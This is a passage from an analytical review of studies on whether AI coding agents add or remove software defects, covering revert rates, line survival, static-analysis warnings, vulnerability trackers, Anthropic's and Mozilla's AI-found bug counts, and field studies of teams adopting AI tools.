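The human rates differ by a factor of about ten because the two studies count different events. The census counts commits that somebody reverted. Kraishan counts a pull request if any later commit to the file it changed most has a message that looks like a revert, but that commit may undo somebody else's work. If, for example, 1% of all commits are reverts and a file receives 12 more commits in the 90 days after a merge, the chance that at least one is a revert is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, even when the original change was sound.

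So Kraishan's 11.5% is not the share of human pull requests that developers undid. The data also don't support explaining some agents' low rates by saying they worked on files that had fewer later commits. The files Codex worked on received slightly more later commits than the human ones did, and Copilot's received fewer.

Differences between projects are a more likely source of error. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects, but 71% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the full dataset came from other projects. Some teams undo a bad change with a labelled revert, while others write over it, which a search of commit messages would miss. If Codex is popular with teams that write over their mistakes, its rate will look low whatever the quality of its code.

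### Lines that somebody later changes

Another approach is to follow each line of code until somebody changes or deletes it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (*Will It Survive?*, 2026) did this for 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects, up to the end of 2025. They estimated a hazard ratio of 0.83, meaning that at any given moment, agents' surviving lines were about 17% less likely than humans' to be changed or deleted.

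That result gives every pull request equal weight. When every line has equal weight, the difference is no longer statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues give an example of how much this choice can matter. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. In this example, 91% of the lines are changed but only 1% of the pull requests are.

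A changed line is weak evidence of a defect, since developers also change code to add features. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed human code. Multiplying 0.83 by the ratio of those shares gives about 0.91, so bug fixes may have changed agents' lines about 9% less often than human lines. This estimate is rough because the shares count commits rather than lines. Xia and Miller found the opposite in a study of 182 projects, where agents' code had a hazard ratio of 1.49 for corrective changes.

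In their later paper, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the analysis to test how much such results depend on the method. For Copilot and other agents that developers supervise, the method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, the result itself depended on the method. In comparisons of code across projects, people changed Devin's lines sooner than human-written ones in 15 of 22 versions when the analysis treated every line as independent. That fell to 3 of 22 when the analysis accounted for one commit often changing many lines in a project. Randomly shuffling the labels produced about as many positive results.

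The way a study identifies bug fixes can also affect its results. Rahman and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, which is about how well two people agree with each other, but keyword rules scored 0.38. For example, a search for "auth" wrongly matches "Co-authored-by", a line that many AI tools add to commit messages. Xia and Miller relied mainly on rules. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's design on other data, the result for corrective maintenance changed with the classifier.

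Both bug-tracing studies also used keywords to find fixes. The rules in Khosravani and Mockus's census worked fairly well, with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.82 on a sample of 288 commits. Both studies are weaker in how they use the fixes than in how they find them.

### Warnings from static analysis

Liu and colleagues counted both new and fixed issues in 302,579 AI-authored commits from 6,299 projects:

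| Type of issue | Introduced | Fixed | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 439,817 | 7,069 fewer |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | Fewer than introduced | An increase of up to 28,931 |
| Security issues | 22,687 | About 15,000 | About 7,600 more |
| All | 484,366 | About 455,000 to 484,000 | About 500 to 29,400 more |

Liu and colleagues report that AI tools introduced more correctness issues than they fixed, but not how many more, so the size of the overall increase is uncertain.

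The method counts fixes more readily than new issues, because a new issue must be on a changed line, while a warning that disappears counts as fixed wherever it was. Suppose an agent deletes the only code that uses an imported library. This causes an unused-import warning, but the warning doesn't count as a new issue because the import line hasn't changed. If the agent later deletes the import, the warning disappears and counts as a fix. The method then records one issue fixed and none introduced, although the agent only removed a problem it had caused.

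Cases like this could easily account for the small net reduction in code smells. The reduction equals 1.6% of the smells fixed, so it would disappear or become an increase if slightly more than 1.6% of those fixes removed smells that AI tools had caused on unchanged lines. Correcting the bias would also worsen the balances for correctness and security.

Only 9.1% of commits introduced any issue that the scanners could detect, with 1.7% introducing a security issue and 0.5% a correctness issue. The 28,931 correctness issues came from 1,650 commits, an average of nearly 18 each, and 23,856 of the issues were undefined names. A single missing definition can cause a warning on every line that uses the name, so there were probably far fewer separate mistakes than warnings. More than a third of the security warnings concern ordinary functions for building file paths, which are dangerous only if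 an attacker can influence the path.

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. Developers did not necessarily repair the other 77%, because issues also count as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the file for other reasons. The study also collected commits from every branch of each project, apparently including branches that nobody merged, and an issue on one of those would be missing from the latest version without having reached users. The survival rate was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, so it doesn't fall steadily with age. This may be because most issues that disappear do so quickly, or because the older commits come from different kinds of projects.

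Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group because they doubted they could find commits made without AI. Kraishan had one, and found suspicious security patterns in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Much of the difference came from passwords and other credentials written directly into the code, which appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. Claude Code was an exception, with suspicious patterns in 9.5% of its pull requests.

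These figures come from simple text searches of the lines that each pull request added. One early search pattern counted ordinary import statements as a security flaw, which inflated that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. The searches also ignore deleted lines, so they don't count the flaws that a pull request removed.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* examined pull requests that were meant to repair bugs. Its researchers ran SonarQube, a static-analysis tool, on 1,210 merged fixes by agents in 206 Python projects, before and after each merge:

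| Agent | Merged bug fixes | Fixes with at least one new issue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 949 | 13.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 106 | 20.8% |
| Cursor | 40 | 22.5% |
| Devin | 100 | 26.0% |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53.3% |

Of the fixes, 190 (15.7%) added an issue. Of the 1,190 new issues, 1,059 were code smells, 83 were security-sensitive code that needed review, and 48 were bugs. Nearly half of the bugs were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which usually crash a Python program when it reaches them. A single Cursor pull request accounted for 233 issues, about a fifth of the total.

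*Beyond Bug Fixes* found one new SonarQube bug warning for every 25 attempted repairs, or 4%. This rate doesn't establish whether the repairs did more good than harm, because SonarQube can't show whether the original bug is gone and misses most errors in a program's logic. The study has no human comparison group, and its 4% can't be compared with the 5% of human security fixes that Li and Paxson found harmful, because they counted errors that developers later had to correct rather than SonarQube warnings.

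The agents also rank differently by scanner warnings than by reverts. Devin introduced the fewest issues per commit in Liu and colleagues' data (0.89) but had the highest revert rate in Kraishan's. Claude introduced the most issues (1.95), yet developers reverted Claude Code's commits less often than human ones.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what people ask agents to do. According to labels that Khosravani and Mockus took from the AIDev dataset, 43.0% of agents' pull requests add features, compared with 29.4% of human ones. Features usually involve more new code than repairs, which should make agents look worse in studies of pull requests. But developers probably give agents the features that are easiest to specify, and those are likely to be safer than average. Agents that commit directly do more bug fixing, so the census compares a different mix of work.

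Agents write a lot of documentation, which can hardly introduce a bug. Even so, 30% of merged agent pull requests in Rahman and colleagues' earlier study added no source code, compared with 38% of human ones. If 10% of all pull requests in each group introduced a bug, and only those that add code could do so, the rates among pull requests that add code would be about 14% for agents and 16% for humans. If Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' sample has a similar mix, leaving out the changes without code would slightly widen the gap in agents' favour.

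Change size explains much of the variation between agents. In Kraishan's data, the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans, so it is not surprising that Claude Code's pull requests were twice as likely to contain a suspicious security pattern. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, the differences between agents also mostly disappeared when the researchers counted issues per changed line.

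Padding code lowers its defect rate per line. Studies should therefore adjust only for differences in size that come from the task, because differences that come from how the agent works are part of the agent's effect.

Reviewers reject many bad changes before these studies count defects. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that maintainers merged 76.8% of closed agent pull requests and 82.8% of human ones. Merge rates differ much more between agents. In Kraishan's data, maintainers had merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's. Devin's high revert rate therefore covers only the pull requests that maintainers considered good enough to merge, and it would probably have been higher if they had merged everything.

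A developer typically starts a task in Codex and looks at the result before opening a pull request, so they can discard bad attempts without leaving a public record. That would help explain Codex's high acceptance rate and low revert rate. Devin opens pull requests from its own account, so more of its failures are public. Some of the difference between the two agents may therefore come from whether review happens in private or in public, rather than from the quality of their code.

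Reviews of agent and human pull requests also differ. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared the two within the same projects. People took part in 42% of the reviews of agents' work and 47% of the reviews of human work, and AI reviewers did the rest alone. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human ones. A merged agent pull request may therefore already include corrections that a person asked for. People also make some corrections themselves. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged agent pull requests and found substantial work by both a person and an agent in 22%, and by a person alone in another 6%.

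A team deciding whether to use agents with its usual reviewers can reasonably measure the result after review. But the results are little help in predicting what would happen if the team merged agents' changes without reading them, and they don't include the time reviewers spend.

Most of these studies include only projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub, where users star projects to bookmark them. Liu and colleagues started with 587,118 candidate repositories, and only 12,770 (2.2%) had enough stars. Popular projects tend to have more tests and stricter reviewers, so results from them probably make agents look safer than they are in small projects with neither.

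The census has no such filter, so it can include very new projects. In a sample of projects that used OpenHands, 68% had adopted it within 30 days of the project's start. Many new projects have few users to report bugs, so a low rate of bug fixes is weak evidence that their code is good. Their developers may also revert commits simply because they are experimenting.

Finally, the agents have changed since these studies collected their data. Kraishan's pull requests end in July 2025, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' in November 2025, and Liu and colleagues' commits in March 2026. Results can change within a few months. In *Will It Survive?*, people changed Devin's lines about as soon as human-written lines over the whole period, but later than human-written lines among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025. Devin may have improved, or its users may have started giving it different work. Either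 way, Devin's 14.5% revert rate from early 2025 is a poor guide to its rate today.

### What a fair comparison would match

As with the archive studies, a fair comparison needs similar tasks from the same projects, the same definition of a defect and the same follow-up period. Each agent change should also be paired with a human change for an equally difficult issue from the same part of the project and the same month, and both changes should go through the same tests and reviewers. The count should include defects that agents repaired. Researchers should not match on the size of the change, because the extra code an agent writes may be part of the harm. It is better to report size as a separate result.

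To estimate a net effect, researchers would also need to count the defects that each change removed. Liu and colleagues counted these but had no human changes for comparison. The studies that include human changes mostly count only signs of harm after a merge. None of these studies can therefore estimate a net effect, even if all their measurements are accurate.

A study must be large to detect a difference in defect rates between agent and human changes. If 5% of human changes introduce a defect, a study needs about 2,200 changes in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. That is roughly the size of Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' sample. Detecting a rise to 6% takes about 8,100 changes in each group. Changes from the same project tend to be alike, so a real study would need more. A study that finds no significant difference may therefore have been too small to detect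 a rise from 5% to 6%, a 20% increase in defects that would matter a great deal to a company making thousands of changes a month.

Even careful matching can't account for everything that leads a developer to choose an agent. Two bugs may have the same label and involve the same file, but the developer may know that one is tricky and fix it themselves. The only reliable solution is to decide at random which issues go to the agent.

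## Public vulnerability records of flaws AI tools caused and flaws they found

By late March 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech had linked 78 published vulnerabilities to AI coding tools. By November, open-source maintainers had patched 629 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models had found. The difference of 551 in AI's favour means very little because the two counts come from such different processes. Each count is still useful on its own if we know what it leaves out.

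### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI tools

The 78 cases come from Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker that a university security lab started in May 2025. ("Vibe coding" means letting AI write software and hardly reading the result.) The tracker works roughly as follows, according to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*:

1. Collect advisories, the public notices that describe a vulnerability and the versions it affects.
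2. Find the commit that repaired the vulnerability, from links in the advisory or by searching GitHub for its identifier.
3. Run `git blame` on the repaired files that matter for security, to find the commits that may have introduced the flaw.
4. Check those commits for an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
5. Have a language model work out what the flaw was, then judge whether each signed commit caused it.

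One of the resulting cases is in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people control through chat apps. Its code for the app Feishu was supposed to act only on messages from approved senders, but it also accepted a match with the sender's display name, which senders can change themselves. An attacker could get past the check by using an approved person's ID as a display name. The tracker attributes this code to Claude Code.

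The 78 cases cover 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, and 43 of them are critical or high in severity. The tracker scanned 46,831 advisories but could trace only the 24% with a known fix, so the 78 cases are 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 advisories it could examine. That figure is the share in which the team detected AI, not the share AI caused. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the team could not detect AI in the remaining cases, but that people did not necessarily write them.

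In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. The main example is OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on AI-written code. Its developers removed most of the AI signatures, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. The true number is surely higher than the confirmed count, but the multiplier is a guess, because most projects probably don't resemble OpenClaw. The tracker also relies on `git blame`, which has blind spots such as fixes that only add lines.

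Some of the 78 may be wrong, however. The lab describes the count in its code repository as a strict lower bound, but also reports a precision of about 80% for the model's initial screening. An AI agent then investigates more thoroughly and can search the project's history. If that investigation removed none of the errors, about 62 of the 78 would be genuine. The agent also decides only whether AI-written code helped cause the vulnerability, so a flaw that a person and a tool both helped cause counts as a full case.

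Claude Code appears most often in the tracker, mostly because it always signs its commits, according to Zhao. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. A tool would therefore appear safer if its company stopped signing the tool's commits. For example, if two tools each cause 100 published vulnerabilities, and one signs 90% of its commits while the other signs 5%, the tracker can find at most about 90 cases for the first and 5 for the second.

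The same bias affects records of repairs. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, looked for AI signatures on the commits that advisories cite, which are usually the repairs. They found 448 advisories with a signature, of which 306 credited Claude and 57 credited Copilot. So Claude leads in both flaws and repairs, as we would expect if signatures determine much of what researchers can see. (The search also matched two human contributors named Devin, and the researchers had to discard 29 advisories as a result.)

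Another approach is to recognise AI-written code by its style. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) did this for more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs, and found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects. Zhao similarly observes in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that an attacker who finds a mistake that a model tends to repeat can search thousands of repositories for it. Ten copies of one flaw may therefore be more dangerous than ten unrelated flaws, even if the CVE count is the same, because the attacker has to discover the flaw only once.

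### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The tracker found about 18 cases in the second half of 2025, then 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. This looks alarming, but the number of cases it finds, $n$, is a product of four things:

$$n = C \times v \times d \times s$$

where:

- $C$ is the number of commits that AI tools have written.
- $v$ is the average number of vulnerabilities per commit.
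- $d$ is the share of those vulnerabilities that somebody has found, published and repaired in public.
- $s$ is the share of those that the tracker can link to an AI tool.

Only $v$ measures how dangerous the tools' code is. If $C$ doubled and $d$ tripled between January and March, the count would rise sixfold with no change in $v$. The actual count rose slightly less than that, from 6 to 35.

Those figures are invented, but $C$ and $d$ probably both rose. Zhao says Claude Code alone wrote more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in one month of early 2026, and that the share was still rising. People are also publishing more vulnerabilities of every kind. In Segal and colleagues' data, GitHub reviewed and published at most 422 advisories in any month of 2025, but between 1,366 and 1,704 a month from March to July 2026. The monthly counts are consistent with AI-written code becoming more dangerous,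 becoming less dangerous or staying equally dangerous.

### Found, confirmed, patched and released

Counts of vulnerabilities found by AI can refer to different stages of handling a flaw. Mozilla's figures for Firefox are among the most useful because they cover flaws that developers have fixed in released versions.

In early 2026, Anthropic's security researchers sent Mozilla a set of Firefox bugs with tests that reproduced each one. Mozilla's engineers confirmed and fixed them before releasing Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that 22 were security flaws, 14 of them high in severity. Mozilla then built its own system for finding bugs with AI. Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had identified, according to Mozilla's *Behind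 the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Mozilla bases the ratings on signs such as memory errors and generally doesn't build an exploit to check them. An attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, so most of the 180 would not have been enough on their own. Mozilla also doesn't say how many findings its engineers rejected. Still, it fixed real flaws in a program that experts had searched for decades, including one bug that was 15 years old and another that was 20.

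Anthropic runs a much broader programme, Project Glasswing, with about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. That number counts findings rather than fixes. For the open-source projects it scanned itself, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 such vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 75.

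The programme's public dashboard gives separate counts for each stage. Openwall (2026) recorded some of the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Judged valid on review | 1,587 of 1,752 | 6,009 of 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | – | 3,635 |
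| Patched | 97 | 629 |

(The May review figures cover only findings that the model had rated high or critical.)

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported vulnerabilities by November, up from 6% in May. They patched 532 between the two dates, while the number of reports grew by 3,491. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years. Some of those are probably false alarms or flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, and Anthropic may have missed some patches released without an advisory, but the gap between reports and patches is too large for these to explain most of it.

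The dashboard describes "patched" vulnerabilities as those with released fixes, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch landed after Anthropic sent the report. A patch that has landed may not have reached users yet. The second definition also counts patches that maintainers would have made without the report.

The label "valid" is also broad, since it covers flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers won't fix. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported vulnerabilities after discovering that many duplicated its other findings. No outside firm checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before they went to maintainers.

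Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared an earlier version of the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The dashboard showed 421 vulnerabilities patched by maintainers, but the ledger showed only 202 as fixed. Garrity also questioned the claimed rate of valid findings because the ledger listed 245 findings as withdrawn. The withdrawals are weak evidence of invalid findings, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to its details creates a new one, but the difference in patch counts is harder to dismiss.

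Garrity's comparison of severity ratings matters more for a net count. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anyone who used Claude's ratings as weights would overstate the benefit. (Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, but these figures come from Anthropic's own ledger.)

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the findings, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic withholds the details because attackers could use them, but it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full text. When the company later releases the text, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't been altered, though a match doesn't show that the finding is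 correct.

Neither Mozilla's account nor Anthropic's dashboard includes the regressions that the fixes caused. If 5% of the fixes introduced a new error, as Li and Paxson estimated for human security fixes, that would be about 14 errors from the 271 Firefox fixes and 31 from the 629 open-source patches. The Firefox rate could be higher because the developers were working unusually fast, fixing 423 security bugs in April 2026 compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Assuming the fixes caused no errors is clearly wrong, but errors on this scale would cancel the benefit only if they were far more serious than the original flaws.

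In these programmes, AI contributes mainly by finding flaws. Records of repairs that agents helped write are less informative. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code, where outsiders can't check the results. Segal and colleagues' 448 advisories are public, but some of the commits they cite may be tests or releases rather than repairs. Agents are becoming more common in this work, with signs of an agent appearing in 1.0% of GitHub's reviewed advisories in 2025 and in 6.4% to 9.9% a month from July to September 2026.

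### What false reports cost

Somebody has to check every report, including the wrong ones. According to Garrity, Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used data transfer tool curl, said that Claude Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in the project. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

That is much worse than the 94.2% valid rate for reviewed findings on Anthropic's dashboard. If only 5.8% of findings were false and errors were independent, the chance of three or more false alarms in five would be about 0.2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Curl's maintainers may apply a stricter standard than the outside firms do, or the model may do worse on code that has few flaws left to find. Either way, an average over hundreds of projects is of little help to a maintainer judging the next report.

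Suppose a report takes two hours to check. At curl's rate of one real vulnerability in five reports, maintainers would spend 10 hours checking reports for each real one, which is worthwhile for most serious flaws. If only one report in 100 were real, they would spend 200 hours, and a volunteer would be better off ignoring the reports. Time spent checking also delays other repairs. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to report more slowly.

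A published CVE isn't proof that a report was worth the effort. In *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), the maintainer of the colour-management library Little CMS complains about people who point an AI agent at popular projects and publish dramatic reports to gain credit on GitHub. The maintainer considers CVE-2026-41254, which involves a maliciously constructed colour profile, a perfect example of the problem. A count of vulnerabilities found with AI could still include it as a full benefit.

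In March 2026, Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced higher standards for the quality and novelty of reports. Mozilla's community newsletter linked the change to the growing volume of AI-assisted reports. By May, Mozilla wrote that AI reports had gone from mostly "unwanted slop" to very good within a few months, and credited better models and better ways of running them. Its earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced too many false alarms to be practical. The newer system has the model write and run a test to trigger each suspected bug, and discards any bug it can't reproduce.

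This change may not help every project. Mozilla chose what to search, built its own filter and had over 100 people contributing code to the effort. A small project gets whatever reports strangers decide to send, and these can waste volunteers' time even when they come from a model that can save Mozilla work.

### Why subtracting the totals is invalid

The totals don't count the same thing. Mozilla groups bugs that it finds internally, and in Firefox 150 it put 316 of them under three CVEs, apparently including all 271 of Claude's. Claude's finds in Firefox 150 alone exceed the tracker's 78 cases by 193 if counted as bugs, but fall short by 75 if counted as CVEs. Other projects assign more than one CVE to a single flaw. Anthropic's list, for example, has two for one flaw in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections.

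The comparison is a little more informative when restricted to one project. Anthropic's list has 13 CVEs for wolfSSL, covering 12 flaws that its models found. One critical flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website belongs to, say, a bank. Georgia Tech's tracker attributes one wolfSSL vulnerability to Devin. It is of medium severity, and exploiting it requires physically interfering with a chip. Based on these records, AI has probably made wolfSSL safer, but that conclusion combines flaws found by one company's models with a flaw attributed to another company's tool, so it isn't evidence for or against letting Devin write more of wolfSSL's code.

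The tracker counts recent mistakes, whereas Claude's findings in Firefox include bugs that people wrote long before AI coding tools existed. The backlog of old flaws eventually runs low. If a project has 300 old flaws, and AI tools remove 100 of them a year while adding 20 new ones, the total falls by 80 a year for three years. After that it rises by 20 a year, unless the tools also catch the new flaws. Mozilla's system could do that, because Mozilla plans to have it scan code changes as developers submit them. But a flaw caught before release gets no CVE, so public records would miss this benefit.

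More effort also goes into finding flaws with AI tools than into finding the flaws those tools introduce. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and hired six firms to check the results. Georgia Tech's tracker counts only flaws that somebody else has already found, published and repaired. An equally determined search of AI-written code would presumably find many more of the flaws AI tools introduce.

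Publishing a fix can also increase the danger for a while, because attackers can study it before everyone has updated. Suppose a hidden flaw causes an expected loss of 0.1 hours a day. Once the fix is public, the loss rises to 5 hours a day until users install it 30 days later. The total is 150 hours, as much as leaving the flaw hidden for 1,500 days, or about four years. But if attackers would have found the flaw themselves after a year, waiting would have caused a loss of about 37 hours in that year and at least another 150 while users updated, so fixing it now is better. Attackers become more likely to find such flaws themselves as they get access to the same models as defenders.

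Delays in warning users make this period longer. GitHub uses the advisories it has reviewed to alert projects that depend on vulnerable code. For advisories that maintainers publish in their own repositories, Segal and colleagues found that the median wait for GitHub's review was 0.4 days between July 2022 and August 2025. In a comparison group made up mostly of 2026 advisories, it was 6.0 days. They don't establish why the wait was longer, but GitHub published nearly three times as many reviewed advisories in the first nine months of 2026 as in any of the previous three full years. If AI-found flaws contributed to that increase, they may be delaying warnings about other flaws.

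A fairer comparison would apply both tracing methods to the same advisories. For each one, researchers would record whether an AI tool wrote the flaw, found it or wrote the repair, and how severe the maintainers considered the flaw. This would measure harm and benefit on the same scale over the same period, and show how often agents merely repair their own mistakes. The comparison still wouldn't show which flaws people would have written or found without AI.

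## Field studies and trials of teams that adopt AI tools

Repository studies compare one change with another, but an AI tool also affects the work around a change. A team that adopts an agent may write more code, read each change less carefully and fix old bugs sooner. Adoption studies can capture all of these effects because they compare a whole team or developer with and without the tool. They come closer than any other evidence to measuring the net effect, although most of them measure output much better than harm.

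### Making a fair comparison

Assigning a tool at random is the most reliable way to learn what would have happened without it. Suppose a company flips a coin for each of 200 developers and gives an agent only to those who get heads. The two groups will be alike on average in skill, workload and everything else, so a large difference in defects afterwards probably comes from the agent.

When developers choose for themselves whether to use an agent, researchers often use the subtraction described earlier, which is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a team that adopts an agent goes from 10 faulty changes a month to 16, while a team that doesn't adopt one goes from 4 to 6. Subtracting the second team's rise of 2 from the first team's rise of 6 gives an estimated effect of 4 faulty changes a month. Comparing the two teams only after the adoption would give 10, which includes the first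 team's higher starting rate. Comparing the first team only with its own past would give 6, which includes the rise that both teams had for some reason other than the agent.

This works only if both teams would have changed by the same amount without the agent, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. They can't test it directly, but they can check whether the teams followed similar trends before adoption. Even if they did, researchers would wrongly attribute a risky rewrite's bugs to the agent if the first team began the rewrite in the month it adopted the agent. Simple before-and-after comparisons are worse still. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulated organisations in which the true effect of AI was known and found that these comparisons overstated it.

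### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed field study, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit their use. The researchers had data on 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs showing who used Cursor or Claude Code each month.

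Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Only part of this increase can be confidently attributed to AI adoption. He and colleagues estimate that part as a 1.46-fold gain, using their preferred model, which compares AI users with coworkers in the same calendar month. The rest of the increase occurred among both users and non-users. AI may have caused some of that too, for example through the company's automated reviewers, but the data aren't sufficient to estimate how much.

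The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed roughly flat, falling slightly. Because the company's total volume grew 3.1 times, that still means about three times as many reverts, along with many more bug fixes. It is less clear that AI caused the extra reverts. In the basic model, a developer's monthly reverts rose by about 26% after they started using AI. Adjusting for calendar month reduced the increase to about 6%, which was not statistically significant. These figures count the reverts each developer made, which may undo somebody else's work.

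The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Difference-in-differences can miss this kind of harm. The change in review affected everyone's code at about the same time, whether or not the author used AI that month. If it let five more faulty changes through per month in each group, subtracting one group's increase from the other's would remove them from the estimate, even though they would all reach the company's customers. Measuring this effect would require comparing separate companies, or teams with their own reviewers.

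### Follow-up fixes and the placebo test

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. For each pull request merged after the company set its goal, they looked for a bug fix by the same developer in the same repository within seven days. Adjusting for pull request size, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open such a fix after a pull request the company had labelled AI-written than after their other pull requests from the same month.

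The extra fixes may not be evidence of faulty code, because someone who is working quickly will probably open more pull requests of every kind, including fixes for unrelated bugs. The researchers therefore ran a placebo test, repeating the comparison with an outcome that defects shouldn't affect. They chose feature pull requests, since a defect in one change gives a developer no particular reason to start a new feature. Developers opened these 4.8 points more often after AI-labelled changes. The researchers put the remaining excess of fixes at 0.3 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.78).

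The test is good evidence against the suspicion that the 5.3 points came from faulty code, but it is too coarse to show that AI-written changes are as safe as others. The p-value implies a margin of error of about two points either way. Authors opened a fix within a week after 45.5% of pull requests, and most of those fixes presumably had nothing to do with the earlier change. If only 4% of changes really needed a quick repair, AI could raise that to 6%, a 50% increase, and the test might not detect it. The test also misses repairs by anyone other than the original author.

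### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Some of the same researchers had already used difference-in-differences on open-source projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 projects that had similar activity over the preceding months but no such file. Most of the 806 projects added the file between August 2024 and March 2025.

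In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. That gain was gone after two months, but the decline in code quality lasted. On average after adoption, static-analysis warnings were 30.3% higher than expected and code complexity was 41.6% higher. (Complexity here is a score for how hard the whole codebase is to follow.)

Much of this is because more code produces more warnings. In a second analysis, He and colleagues controlled for the size of the codebase and found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. So Cursor probably didn't make a typical line of code much more likely to trigger a warning. Maintainers still have to deal with all the extra warnings, but an unknown share are false alarms or harmless code smells.

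A settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and many developers may have stopped using it. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who edited the settings file made at least 80% of the commits, which supports the view that Cursor caused these effects. The comparison projects could also have used Copilot or a chatbot, so the study estimates only the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers were already doing.

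*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used a similar design and counted a project as an adopter from its first pull request by an agent. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%.

### Differences between sites

The results behind these averages differ greatly between teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) grouped projects by the maturity of their AI practices, judged from the AI configuration they had committed. After adoption, quality measures generally kept getting worse in the least mature projects, while in the others they levelled off after an initial decline. Teams that write careful instructions for an agent probably also review its work carefully, so this result doesn't show that adding a configuration file protects a project.

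The company that doubled its output was an unusually favourable place to adopt AI because it had unlimited tools and many new repositories. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. A bank with decades-old code can't assume it would get the same gains or the same flat revert rate.

Other data look worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes figures from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had both grown several times faster than individual output. The rise in incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with a flat revert rate, unless teams repair most incidents without reverting anything or the companies differ a great deal. The Faros figures are trends over time, so something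 other than AI may have caused part of the rise.

### Controlled experiments

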